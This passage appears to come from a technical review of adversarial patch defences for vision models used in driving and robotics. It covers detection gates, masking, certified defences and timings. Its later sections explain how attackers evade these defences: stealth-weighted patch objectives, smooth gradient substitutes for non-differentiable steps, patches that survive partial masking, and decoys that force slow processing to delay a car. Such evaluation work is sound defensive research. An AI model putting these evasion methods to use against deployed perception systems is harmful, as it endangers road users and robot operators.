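### Saliuitl: a gate built from 20 thresholds

In *Saliuitl*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg build their gate from values that the protected model already computes. An early layer of a convolutional network turns the image into a stack of feature maps, grids that show where simple patterns such as edges occur. Saliuitl sums these maps into one grid and compares every cell with 20 thresholds, evenly spaced from zero to 95% of the grid's highest value. At each threshold, it counts the active cells and the clusters they form, then computes the mean and standard deviation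 of the distances within clusters.

Suppose the highest value in the grid is 100. An ordinary street scene might have 60 active cells in nine clusters at a threshold of 50, but only five cells in one cluster at 80. A scene with a patch might have 90 active cells at 50 and still have 70 at 80, packed into one cluster. Saliuitl uses the changes between thresholds, so it doesn't depend on choosing one good threshold. A small neural network takes all 4 × 20 = 80 values and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score is high enough, Saliuitl classifies the image as attacked.

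Saliuitl starts recovery at the highest threshold, where the mask is smallest. It inpaints the pixels under the active clusters and runs the model again, then repeats both steps with the larger mask from the next threshold. With a classifier, it stops when the label changes. With an object detector, it collects newly found objects until a mask would cover half the image or no thresholds remain. One flagged image can therefore need 20 inpaintings and 20 extra detector runs. Each round starts from the original image, so a graphics card with enough memory could process several rounds together.

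Jujutsu's transplant test already made an explicit detection decision, although Byrd Victorica and colleagues, who developed Saliuitl, say earlier recovery methods lacked one. Saliuitl's detection step should be faster because it needs only the model's ordinary forward pass, while Jujutsu takes 340 ms to compute a saliency map. Saliuitl's step also ignores the model's labels, so it works with object detectors and against untargeted attacks. However, it must be trained on attacked images. Jujutsu needs none, and it inpaints a flagged image only once.

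For each defence, the table shows the percentage of successfully attacked images that it recovered, then the percentage of clean images whose output it spoiled. The certified defence is ObjectSeeker for the object-detection datasets INRIA and Pascal VOC, and PatchCleanser for ImageNet.

| Attack | Saliuitl | NutNet | PAD | Certified defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, one patch | 59.1 / 1.5 | 31.8 / 15.2 | 31.8 / 30.3 | 65.2 / 0.0 |
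| INRIA, patches on several objects | 47.5 / 0.0 | 12.9 / 7.3 | 22.4 / 25.1 | 41.9 / 0.0 |
| Pascal VOC, one patch | 54.0 / 2.9 | 16.4 / 15.4 | 29.4 / 25.7 | 64.8 / 0.6 |
| ImageNet, one patch | 88.7 / 0.7 | 90.9 / 6.8 | 88.4 / 20.7 | 59.5 / 57.2 |
| ImageNet, four patches | 84.4 / 0.9 | 90.4 / 9.0 | 82.2 / 19.6 | 6.3 / 6.4 |

Saliuitl's main advantage is that it rarely damages clean images. ObjectSeeker recovered more single-patch images, but it also reported many duplicate or non-existent objects, which the recovery rate doesn't count. The single-patch INRIA percentages match counts out of 66, so that comparison probably used few images. Triangular patches were harder for Saliuitl, which recovered 50.7% of the ImageNet images attacked with them and spoiled 6.1% of clean images.

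Byrd Victorica and colleagues chose the best of 100 alarm levels for each attack, and also tuned the competing defences. A car would have to use the same level for all attacks, so its results would probably be worse.

The Saliuitl paper reports tests on an NVIDIA T4 graphics card with the alarm level fixed at 0.5. Running time grew linearly with the number of thresholds. With four thresholds, it was close to the running time of Themis, a defence designed for speed, but larger sets could make Saliuitl slower than the certified defences. The paper plots the times without listing them, on a scale that runs to 4.5 seconds for object detection. The accuracy results used 20 thresholds, so the running time with four gives little indication of how fast Saliuitl is at its published accuracy.

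### ADAV: comparing a frame with the recent past

Jaden Mu's *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* describes ADAV, which uses earlier video frames as its gate. The detector it protects, YOLOv5s, produces 25,200 candidate boxes per frame before discarding the weak ones. ADAV computes the mean squared difference between this full set of outputs and the set from half a second earlier. The difference averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) for two clean frames and 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when only one of the frames contained a patch.

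If the difference exceeds a tuned threshold, ADAV computes how much each pixel contributed to it. It adds up the contributions within squares of 20 by 20 pixels and paints a square a neutral colour if its total exceeds

median + λ × interquartile range

where the interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the totals. With a median of 10, a range of 4 and λ set to 5, ADAV would cover every square above 30. It then runs the detector again and stores the new output for later comparisons.

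Mu tested ADAV on 100 dashcam videos and on copies with a moving patch pasted in, 133 minutes in all. On a T4 GPU, the undefended detector ran at 63 frames a second. With ADAV, it ran at 56 on clean video (about 18 ms per frame) and 20 on attacked video (about 50 ms). ADAV raised mAP on attacked video from 0.22 to 0.36 and lowered it on clean video from 0.46 to 0.44. LGS reached 0.30 on attacked video and 0.38 on clean video, at 35 frames a second. ADAV's 50 ms includes the detector, but it takes up all the time between frames from a 20 Hz camera and leaves none for planning or steering.

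ADAV flagged 95% of frames in which the patch was more than 0.8 times its training size, but only 52% of frames with smaller patches. The published accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 19% of clean frames. If those frames took 50 ms each and the other clean frames took 16 ms, clean video would run at about 45 frames a second, rather than the 56 reported in the speed test. The detection test may have used harder clean frames than the speed test.

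New objects are a problem because they also change the detector's output. If a child steps out from between two parked cars and the change is large enough to raise an alarm, the pixels responsible are likely to be the child's, and ADAV could paint over them. It would then store an output without the child as its next reference. Mu argues that false alarms matter less because a clean image may contain no outlying squares, but a new object could well produce some. The small loss of mAP on clean video suggests that this is uncommon, though mAP doesn't measure performance on new objects separately.

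One child changes few of the 25,200 boxes, so ADAV may not raise an alarm. That would protect the child from being painted over, but a patch that hides only its wearer would also go undetected. Mu tested a patch designed to suppress most detections in the scene, which is much easier to detect.

The comparison fails if a patch is present from the first frame. ADAV assumes that the first half-second of video is clean, or that another defence such as LGS has cleaned it. If the patch is already hiding objects during that time, the output from later frames will match the output from the attacked ones. The tests didn't cover this case, because Mu always added the patch at least one second into the video. Missing a patch later in the drive can have a similar effect. At 30 frames a second, the output from a missed frame becomes the reference for the frame 15 places later, which may then look normal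 too.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes a check that adds defensive patches with randomised content and positions to the image. The check takes about 0.1 seconds per image, or two frames at 20 Hz.

### NutNet: a very small autoencoder

*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents NutNet, a defence that searches every image for patches but uses a network with only about 5,000 parameters, compared with about a million in SAC's segmentation network. NutNet divides a 416-by-416-pixel image into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 pixels. An autoencoder rebuilds each block, and a large difference from the original suggests a patch.

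An autoencoder trained only on clean pictures may learn to copy whatever it receives, including patches. Lin and colleagues therefore paste noise of various shapes into some training images and teach the network to turn those images into random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The network should then reproduce clean blocks almost unchanged and badly distort unfamiliar ones. This training needs no examples of adversarial patches.

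To make a mask from the reconstruction errors, NutNet first selects blocks with a high average error, then greys out only the pixels in those blocks that have a high error themselves. If a patch covers 100 of a block's 169 pixels, NutNet can mask roughly those 100 and keep the rest. A single badly reconstructed pixel in another block stays visible because that block's average error is low.

With NutNet, as with PAD, the detector runs only once. In Lin and colleagues' tests, NutNet added 8% to the inference time. It raised AP under hiding attacks from 49.3% to 72.6% and reduced AP for the false objects in appearing attacks from 80.1% to 2.0%, with a 0.4% loss on clean images. Zheng and colleagues measured a larger loss on clean images in their benchmark, about 3.3 points of AP. If their time of 71 ms per image includes the detector, an 8% overhead would mean that NutNet takes about 5 ms of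 it.

The block size limits which patches NutNet can find. Lin and colleagues chose 13-pixel blocks because effective patches in earlier attacks were at least about one thirtieth of the image's height. When a driving photograph 1,600 pixels wide is resized to 416 pixels, a 30-pixel patch shrinks to about 8 pixels and fills little more than a third of one block. Smaller blocks would catch more of these patches but cause more false alarms.

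### PatchBlock: using the idle processor

In embedded computers, the central processor (CPU) often has little to do while the graphics processor (GPU) runs the vision model. PatchBlock, a defence by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, cleans images on the CPU before passing them to the GPU.

Like PAD, PatchBlock measures the mutual information between neighbouring windows about 50 pixels wide. Comparing windows only with their neighbours, instead of with the whole image, reduced the time for this step from about 250 to 60 ms on a laptop. An isolation forest then looks for unusual windows by splitting the data repeatedly and recording how soon each item ends up alone. Among the values 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9, for example, one split at 6 isolates the 9. PatchBlock chooses splits that separate the data well, which takes fewer steps than splitting at random.

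PatchBlock simplifies the most unusual windows of an image using singular value decomposition, which rewrites a block of pixels as a sum of simple patterns. PatchBlock keeps the patterns that carry 85 to 90% of the information and drops the rest. The method has no separate step to decide whether an image contains a patch, so it also alters the most unusual parts of clean images.

PatchBlock raised a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy under Brown and colleagues' patch from 3.0% to 67.95% on a Jetson Orin. The table gives PatchBlock's running time per image on each computer, excluding the model's own running time.

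| Computer | PatchBlock, classification | ResNet-50 alone | PatchBlock, person detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with Intel Core i7 | 74 ms | 18 ms | 326 ms |
| Jetson Orin | 204 ms | 61 ms | 782 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 318 ms | 72 ms | 1,384 ms |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe this as running in real time without reducing throughput, but their figures don't support that for single images. On the Orin Nano, the CPU finishes about 3 images a second, while the classifier alone could handle 14. They suggest processing two to four images together on the CPU, which could raise throughput but wouldn't shorten the wait for each image. For person detection on the same computer, each image takes nearly 1.4 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 19 m in that time.

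The evidence for person detection is also weak. The INRIA results compare an accuracy of 14.28% under attack with an average precision of 92.86% with PatchBlock, which are different measures. The percentages are identical on all three computers and close to 2/14 and 13/14, so the test may have used only a few images or people.

### CertMask: one round of masking

To save the time needed to find a patch, PatchCleanser, a certified defence for classifiers, tries masks all over the image and classifies one masked copy for each position. If a patch is present, a copy whose mask hides it completely should get a different label from the others. PatchCleanser then applies all the masks again to any copy whose label differs from the rest, to check which label is reliable. With n masks, this can take on the order of n² classifications.

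*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeating the masking by overlapping the masks so that, wherever the patch is, at least k masks each cover it completely. If the classifier gives every masked copy of the image the same label, CertMask returns that label. If the labels differ and one appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that one, because it probably comes from the k copies in which a mask hid the patch. Otherwise, it returns the most common label.

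The number of masks is

N = ⌈a × L / (M − P)⌉ × ⌈b × L / (M − P)⌉

for a square image, mask and patch with sides L, M and P. The brackets mean rounding up, and a × b = k. Lyu and colleagues used 224-pixel images and k = 3 × 2 = 6. A patch covering 3% of the image is about 39 pixels wide, and their mask for it was 56 pixels wide. The formula gives ⌈672 / 17⌉ × ⌈448 / 17⌉ = 40 × 27 = 1,080 masks.

Growth in proportion to n therefore doesn't make CertMask fast. Lyu and colleagues report no running times, but at the 5.56 ms that one classification took in the Jujutsu tests, 1,080 classifications would take about 6 seconds if run one after another, and less in large batches. CertMask also doesn't always need fewer classifications than PatchCleanser. With 56-pixel masks, PatchCleanser needs 14 × 14 = 196 masks to cover every position once, and two full rounds would take over 38,000 classifications.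 With 100-pixel masks, the first round takes only 16, and a full second round brings the total to 272. PatchCleanser also skips the second round when all copies agree, as they should on many clean images.

CertMask's gain in accuracy is clearer. With a vision transformer on ImageNet and patches covering 2% of the image, its certified accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Its accuracy on clean images was 84.5%, close to the undefended model's 84.8%.

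Raising k from 1 to 6 increased clean accuracy from 82.0% to 84.5% and reduced certified accuracy from 78.6% to 74.0%. Lyu and colleagues attribute the increase to fewer masks, but their formula gives more masks as k rises. The decision rule is a more likely cause. When k is 1, a single mask covering an important part of the object can produce a wrong label that appears exactly once, and CertMask then returns that label.

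Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on partly covered images, which may be essential. They report a clean accuracy of 81.6% for PatchCleanser with a ResNet. In the *Saliuitl* tests, however, PatchCleanser made 57.2% of correct answers on clean images wrong. CertMask also requires the defender to know the patch's size and assumes only one patch. It returns a single label, so a driving system would need a different version for object detection.

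### AdROD: a different detector for every frame

A patch made for one detector often works less well on another, so AdROD generates new versions of its detector from random noise for every frame. A network that generated all the weights of YOLO-small would need 635 million parameters, so Wu and colleagues generate only a correction to the original weights:

Θ′ = Θ + BA

Here Θ holds the original weights of one layer, and B and A are narrow matrices. For a layer with 512 × 512 weights, a full replacement has 262,144 values, while B and A together have 4 × (512 + 512) = 4,096. This reduces the generating network to about 10 million parameters.

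Each version also receives its own scrambled image, with the pixels rearranged inside blocks of 4 by 4, and is trained to detect objects in such images. Against a stop-sign patch, varying the weights alone reduced the attack's success rate from 70.5% to 61.3%, and scrambling alone reduced it to 49.8%. Together they reduced it to 19.5%, but the detector's mAP on clean images fell from 56.2% to 42.4%. The continuous version, AdROD-I, has a mAP of 54.1% on clean images. It recovers most of the loss by adding the original detector's results. It also discards uncertain boxes unless the generated detectors' outputs for them differ strongly, which tends to happen around attacked objects.

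The on-demand version, AdROD-II, adds 3% to the running time until a tracked object has been missing for three frames. At 20 Hz, the third missed frame arrives 100 ms after the first. Reacting after one missed frame instead reduced the attack's outdoor success rate from 5.8% to 3.3%, but ordinary detection errors then triggered the defence almost constantly.

Wu and colleagues report that AdROD-II runs at 68.7 frames a second when idle on a Jetson AGX Xavier, faster than the undefended detector's 66.9, even though the defence adds computation. The 66.9 figure probably comes from a separate measurement, because the speeds of both versions of the defence match their stated overheads if the undefended detector ran at about 71 frames a second.

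Like ADAV, AdROD-II must have seen an object before the patch hides it. AdROD-I doesn't have this limitation but is much slower. Both versions did less well in a third-party test with a car moving at 20 km/h, where one patch succeeded in 75.9% of frames without a defence, 31.0% with AdROD-I and 34.5% with AdROD-II. Neither version addresses appearing attacks.

### Detect and Suppress: editing the model's internal state

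A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, leave the image alone and alter the numbers inside such a model. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal state into a small number of active features, to find a feature that switches on when a patch is in view. A simple linear classifier then reads the internal state at an early layer and estimates whether there is an attack. If so, the defence changes the state h at a later layer to

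h′ = h − λ × z × d

where z is the strength of the feature, d is its direction and λ sets how much to remove. With z = 4 and λ = 0.3, the defence subtracts 1.2 times d. It needs no mask, no inpainting and no second run of the model. This should take very little time, but Horiba and colleagues report no measurements.

The evaluation covered ten simulated robot tasks, with 500 attempts per setting. When the patch appeared for ten short intervals, the model π0.5 completed 26.0% of attempts without the defence and 32.4% with it. With three intervals, the figures were 46.8% and 49.2%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A smaller model, SmolVLA, gained only 1.0 and 1.4 points in the same two settings, and the defence lowered its success rate without an attack from 41.4% to 36.6%.

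The gate is essential because suppressing the feature all the time reduced π0.5's success rate without an attack from 54.4% to 35.2%. This also explains why the defence fails when the patch stays in view and triggers the gate constantly. Under a continuous attack, π0.5 completed 12.4% of attempts without the defence and 9.0% with it. For driving, this result matters more than the gains under intermittent attack.

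The gate's detection rate also depends on the patches used to train it. It flagged every frame with a random-noise patch, but only 5.7% of frames with a plain white patch and 2.2% with a black one.

### Timings and weaknesses

The times below come from different computers, models and image sizes, and only some include the protected model, so they don't rank the designs.

| Design | Stages kept | Measured time per image | Hardware | Main weakness |
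|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliuitl | All five, with restoration only after an alarm | Plotted without exact values | NVIDIA T4 | May inpaint a flagged image 20 times |
| ADAV | Detection decision; localisation, masking and a second run after an alarm | 18 ms clean, 50 ms attacked, including the detector | NVIDIA T4 | Needs clean earlier frames |
| NutNet | Localisation and masking | 8% more than the undefended detector | Relative figure only | Can miss patches much smaller than a block |
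| PatchBlock | Localisation and partial removal | 326, 782 and 1,384 ms for person detection, without the detector | Laptop, Jetson Orin, Jetson Orin Nano | Too slow for each video frame |
| CertMask | Masking, with many runs of the classifier | None | None | Needs the patch size and many masked copies |
| AdROD-I | None; runs ten altered detectors | 185 ms, including the detector | Jetson AGX Xavier | High cost on every frame |
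| AdROD-II | Detection decision; altered detectors after an alarm | 15 ms idle, 72 ms on average under attack, including the detector | Jetson AGX Xavier | Must detect the object before it vanishes |
| Detect and Suppress | Detection decision; changes the internal state after an alarm | None | None | No benefit when the patch stays in view |

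## Attackers who know the defence

Most results so far come from patches whose makers ignored the defence. An attacker who knows the defence can train a patch against both it and the vision model. They can make the patch harder to locate, keep it below the alarm level or design it to survive masking and restoration. The attacker can also make the defence too slow to be useful without changing the output.

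Training a patch to go unnoticed usually means maximising a sum of the form

strength of the attack − β × visibility to the defence

where β sets how much the attacker cares about being caught. With β at zero, the result is an ordinary patch. With a large β, the defence may miss the patch, but the patch may no longer fool the model. If a search finds no patch that does well on both terms, either no such patch exists or the search was too weak.

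### Hiding from Jujutsu's saliency map

Chen and colleagues trained patches to produce the attacker's label with saliency close to zero, so that Jujutsu would place its box elsewhere. The patches covered 7% of the image, and for each dataset they kept the most successful of four values of β. These patches succeeded 4.9% of the time on average against Jujutsu, compared with 99% for patches aimed at undefended classifiers.

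Chen and colleagues explain the drop as a conflict between the two aims, since a patch must have a large influence to control the label and a small one to stay out of the saliency map. This is plausible, but a patch can have low saliency and still have a large influence, because a gradient only measures how the score responds to a small change in a pixel. If a patch makes a classifier give "toaster" a score of 99.9%, a slight change to one patch pixel may hardly move that score, even though removing the whole patch would change the label.

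The attack's goal was also stricter than necessary, because Jujutsu puts its box on the highest value in the smoothed map, and a patch escapes as soon as another part of the image scores higher. Training stopped once the patch evaded the box, so some runs may have ended before the patch became effective again.

The search was small because computing a saliency map at every training step is slow. Chen and colleagues cut the noisy copies per map from 50 to 5 and used 200 training images with 500 steps each over 20 epochs (passes through the images). That makes 2 million steps, compared with up to 60 million in their standard setting of 2,000 images, 1,000 steps and 30 epochs. One patch for Place365 still took about 18 days, and they estimated that their previous setup would have taken about 540 days.

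The 4.9% is therefore Jujutsu's result against a small search. An attacker can train a universal patch once and print it many times, so a long search may be worthwhile. With 30 times the hardware, the 540-day job could in principle finish in 18 days.

### Surviving a partial repair

Chen and colleagues' second attack is designed to survive the repair after Jujutsu finds the patch. During training they disabled a random 50% or 75% of the patch's pixels, so that the remaining ones had to produce the attacker's label alone. At 75%, training made no progress and the success rate was close to zero on all four datasets. At 50%, the patches succeeded between 28% and about 60% of the time, averaging 48%. In many of these cases the restored image kept the attacker's label, and Jujutsu then withdrew its correct alarm.

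Masking the whole box lowered the average from 48% to 22% and raised the false positive rate by only 0.23 points. Some attacks still succeeded because Jujutsu never restored the image. On ImageNet, the patch trained for 50% masking fooled the undefended classifier 76.8% of the time, compared with 99% for an ordinary patch, and Jujutsu missed 23.5% of the resulting adversarial images. The patch's lower reliability helped it evade the transplant test, as with the smallest CelebA patch.

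Lin and colleagues concluded that the few patch pixels NutNet misses can almost never cause a successful attack. When they masked a random half of an ordinary patch, YOLOv2's AP rose from 21.8% to 72.2%, and with 90% masked it was 78.3%. Their conclusion may not hold for a patch trained to work with half its pixels missing, although Chen and colleagues demonstrated such patches only on classifiers.

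### Strength against stealth in NutNet and Saliuitl

NutNet looks for areas that its autoencoder rebuilds badly, so Lin and colleagues trained patches that the autoencoder could rebuild well. The table gives the average precision (AP) for detecting people, in per cent, first without NutNet and then with it. On clean images, the three undefended detectors scored 84.7, 96.1 and 95.5.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 |
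|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.0 → 78.0 | 20.6 → 83.7 | 41.7 → 82.9 |
| Adaptive, small weight on stealth | 52.0 → 78.6 | 42.9 → 76.9 | 45.6 → 85.2 |
| Adaptive, large weight on stealth | 78.0 → 79.6 | 63.0 → 80.5 | 66.0 → 84.9 |

An attacker who knew about NutNet gained at most 6.8 points, on YOLOv3. On the other two detectors, the adaptive patches did slightly less damage than the ordinary patch when NutNet was running. A similar attack on SAC left YOLOv3 with a score of only 43.7.

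Lin and colleagues also compared the direction in which each patch should change to fool the detector with the direction that would help it evade NutNet. The angle between them was always more than 90 degrees. They concluded that progress on one aim necessarily sets back the other. That conclusion is too strong, because only exactly opposite directions rule out progress on both. If the angle is 120 degrees, a small step halfway between the two directions is 60 degrees from each and, because cos 60° = 0.5, makes half as much progress on each aim as a step of the same size devoted to that aim alone. The measurements show that the attack is difficult, which fits the table, but not that it is impossible.

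*Saliuitl* tests a wider range of trade-offs, with seven weights on stealth from 0 to 0.95 and five patches for each. The patches were optimised to attack person detection on INRIA and to lower the score from Saliuitl's alarm network. (The printed objective adds the alarm score instead of subtracting it, which would reward detection, so the sign is probably a misprint.) More weight on stealth reduced both the share of attacks detected and the share recovered, but it also made the patches much less effective. The paper gives these results only as plots.

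The strength of this test depends on how the attack handles the inputs to Saliuitl's alarm network. These are counts of active cells and clusters, which change in jumps as the patch changes, so the attacker needs some approximation to work out which way to adjust each pixel.

The same patches also lowered the recovery rates of most other defences, including PAD and NutNet, even though the patches weren't trained against them. The certified defence ObjectSeeker was the exception. An attacker may therefore not need to know which defence a car uses.

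### When the gradient is missing

Patch training relies on gradients, but many defences include a step that has no useful gradient. If a defence covers every pixel with a suspicion score of at least 0.5, lowering a pixel's score from 0.70 to 0.69 leaves it covered, so the gradient is zero and can't guide the optimiser towards a lower score.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) objected to treating this obstacle as robustness. A defence can defeat gradient-based attacks only because the gradients are unusable, even though patches that beat it still exist. In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues apply Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's remedy to a patch defence. The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but replaces the hard step with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients. In the example above, the smooth curve 1 /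 (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))), where s is the suspicion score, gives 0.881 at 0.70 and 0.870 at 0.69. This small difference gives the optimiser a direction in which to change the patch.

Chen and colleagues used a similar substitution in their saliency attack. NutNet's mask step isn't differentiable, so Lin and colleagues trained their attack against the reconstruction error instead. NutNet's good results may therefore be partly due to the attack leaving out the mask step.

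The same objection applies to the adaptive tests in the 2025 benchmark. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive patches easily bypassed SAC but hardly changed PAD's performance. They attribute PAD's resistance to its use of SAM and semantic differences, which make gradient-based optimisation hard. They report the results in a chart without exact values.

Zheng and colleagues treated SAM's gradients as untraceable, so they attacked PAD without using its gradients and instead trained the patch to resemble its surroundings in content and in image characteristics. This is a reasonable way to attack PAD's two cues, but it tests only one substitute objective and doesn't show whether PAD resists an attacker who approximates the whole pipeline.

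SAM is also a poor barrier in principle, since it is a neural network and the attacks in *Robust SAM* succeeded against it. An attacker would probably find it harder to approximate PAD's comparison of pixel values, its JPEG rounding, its threshold and its choice of masks. PAD's running time would also slow the attacker, since 1,000 training steps at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours even with only one image per step. Speeding up PAD for use in a car would also speed up this training.

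PAD's resistance in the benchmark is weak evidence that it would withstand a stronger attack, because patches trained against Saliuitl reduced PAD's recovery rate without targeting PAD. PAD may still be robust, because making a patch blend into its surroundings limits which pixels the attacker can use. In the benchmark, patches that suppressed the cues used by Jedi and Zmask lost much of their effect. LGS was easier to bypass because many effective patches can be made smooth.

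The benchmark's ranking also relies on attacks of different quality. Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attacks that the defences' inventors had published for SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, but designed their own for PAD, LGS, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard. A defence could therefore rank well because its inventors had published a weak attack.

Randomness raises a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues found DIFFender less vulnerable than NutNet and attributed this to the random noise in its diffusion model. But attackers already average over random positions and rotations when they train a printed patch, and they could average over the noise too, though this would take many more runs of a slow model. Ma and colleagues claim strong robustness to adaptive attacks for DisPatch, which also uses a diffusion model. They assume the attacker knows the detector's weights and can design patches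 to defeat DisPatch. A convincing test would have to average over DisPatch's random regenerations and approximate the clustering step that chooses which pixels to replace.

### PatchZero: training on the stronger attack

Xu and colleagues used approximated gradients to both train and test their defence, PatchZero. Its network gives every pixel a probability of being clean and applies a threshold of 0.5. For the attack, they replaced the threshold with a smooth curve so that they could optimise the patch against both the protected model and the patch detector.

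An untrained patch detector gives almost random gradients, so attacks based on them would be poor training material. Xu and colleagues therefore began with patches that targeted only the protected model. When the patch detector started to converge, they switched to patches that attacked both networks and made new ones at every training step using the latest weights. The patches became more granular as training went on, and the patch detector learned to detect them as they changed.

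The table compares the two kinds of attack. Results are accuracy in per cent for the classification datasets, ImageNet and RESISC-45 (aerial and satellite scenes), and AP for the object-detection dataset, Pascal VOC. The pixel limit is the largest change the attacker could make to a patch pixel, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Pixel limit | No defence | Perfect mask | Patch ignores PatchZero | Patch also attacks PatchZero |
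|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 14.35 | 81.42 | 75.60 | 55.46 |
| ImageNet | 0.3 | 9.40 | 81.34 | 76.80 | 70.02 |
| RESISC-45 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| RESISC-45 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 76.4 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.3 | 6.5 | 43.0 | 41.5 | 35.1 |

PatchZero kept much of its benefit when the attacker targeted it, which is better evidence than a test in which the attacker has no usable gradient. The largest loss, 20 points, came on ImageNet with the limit at 1.0. Of the ImageNet tests, this one is closest to a real patch attack, in which the attacker can choose any pixel values. The object-detection result used a limit of 0.3, so it may overstate PatchZero's protection against a printed patch.

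Xu and colleagues say that PatchZero's advantage over earlier defences grows under adaptive attack. On ImageNet, PatchZero scored 55.46% under adaptive attack, below the 64.30% that PatchCleanser scored under an ordinary attack with the same limit. They didn't adapt the attack to PatchCleanser, but PatchCleanser's certificate holds against any patch within its stated limits, a guarantee that PatchZero's training doesn't provide.

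Missing even a few patch pixels can reduce accuracy substantially. On RESISC-45, the share of patch pixels that PatchZero found fell from 99.8% to 98.8% when the attack targeted PatchZero itself, and accuracy in the matching test fell by 8.6 points. The patches covered 9% of a 256-by-256-pixel image, or about 5,900 pixels, so the average number missed rose from about 12 to 71. If PatchZero had instead missed 1% of the patches completely, accuracy should have fallen by only about one point. Xu and colleagues observed that the exposed pixels, especially along the patch's border, can affect the result.

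PatchZero also adds little to the running time. On one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, processing ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 8 minutes with the classifier alone, 12 minutes with PatchZero and 758 minutes with PatchCleanser. PatchZero therefore added an average of 4.8 ms per image.

### Forcing the slow path

Every attack described so far has to fool both the model and the defence, but an attacker who only wants to delay the car doesn't have to do both. If the defence is gated, he can use anything that raises the alarm, including an ordinary patch that the defence recognises and removes correctly.

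In the earlier example, a gated defence needs 120 ms for a flagged frame, and the camera delivers a frame every 50 ms. If every frame raises an alarm and the system processes them in order, each frame adds 70 ms to the backlog. The first result arrives 120 ms after its frame was taken, and the tenth arrives 750 ms after. A car at 50 km/h travels 10.4 m in 750 ms. Skipping frames stops the backlog from growing, but the system then processes fewer than half of the frames, and each result still takes at least 120 ms.

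In Saliuitl's classification version, a harmless decoy could take longer to process than a real attack. Recovery ends when the label changes, and removing part of a real patch may change it early. A decoy that triggers the alarm without affecting the label doesn't end recovery early, unless the inpainting itself damages the object. The version of Jujutsu that handles several patches has a similar weakness, because each extra patch adds another round of detection and restoration.

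*SlowTrack* (2024), which Zheng and colleagues cite among patch attacks, uses adversarial examples to increase the latency of camera-based perception in autonomous driving. It targets the perception system, so it doesn't show how much delay an attacker could add by triggering a patch defence.

The adaptive tests of Jujutsu and Saliuitl measure whether patches evade or survive the defence, but not how long the defence takes when an attacker is trying to trigger it. The closest evidence comes from two gated designs, ADAV and AdROD-II, which both became much slower under ordinary attacks. Neither was timed against patches designed to cause the longest delay.

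NutNet searches every image with the same small network, so it has no gate for an attacker to trigger. A gated defence could limit how many restorations it runs in a given period, but an attacker could use up the allowance with a decoy before the real patch comes into view. Once the allowance runs out, the defence could cover the suspect area with a constant colour, which would keep the delay short and still remove the patch if the defence has located it.
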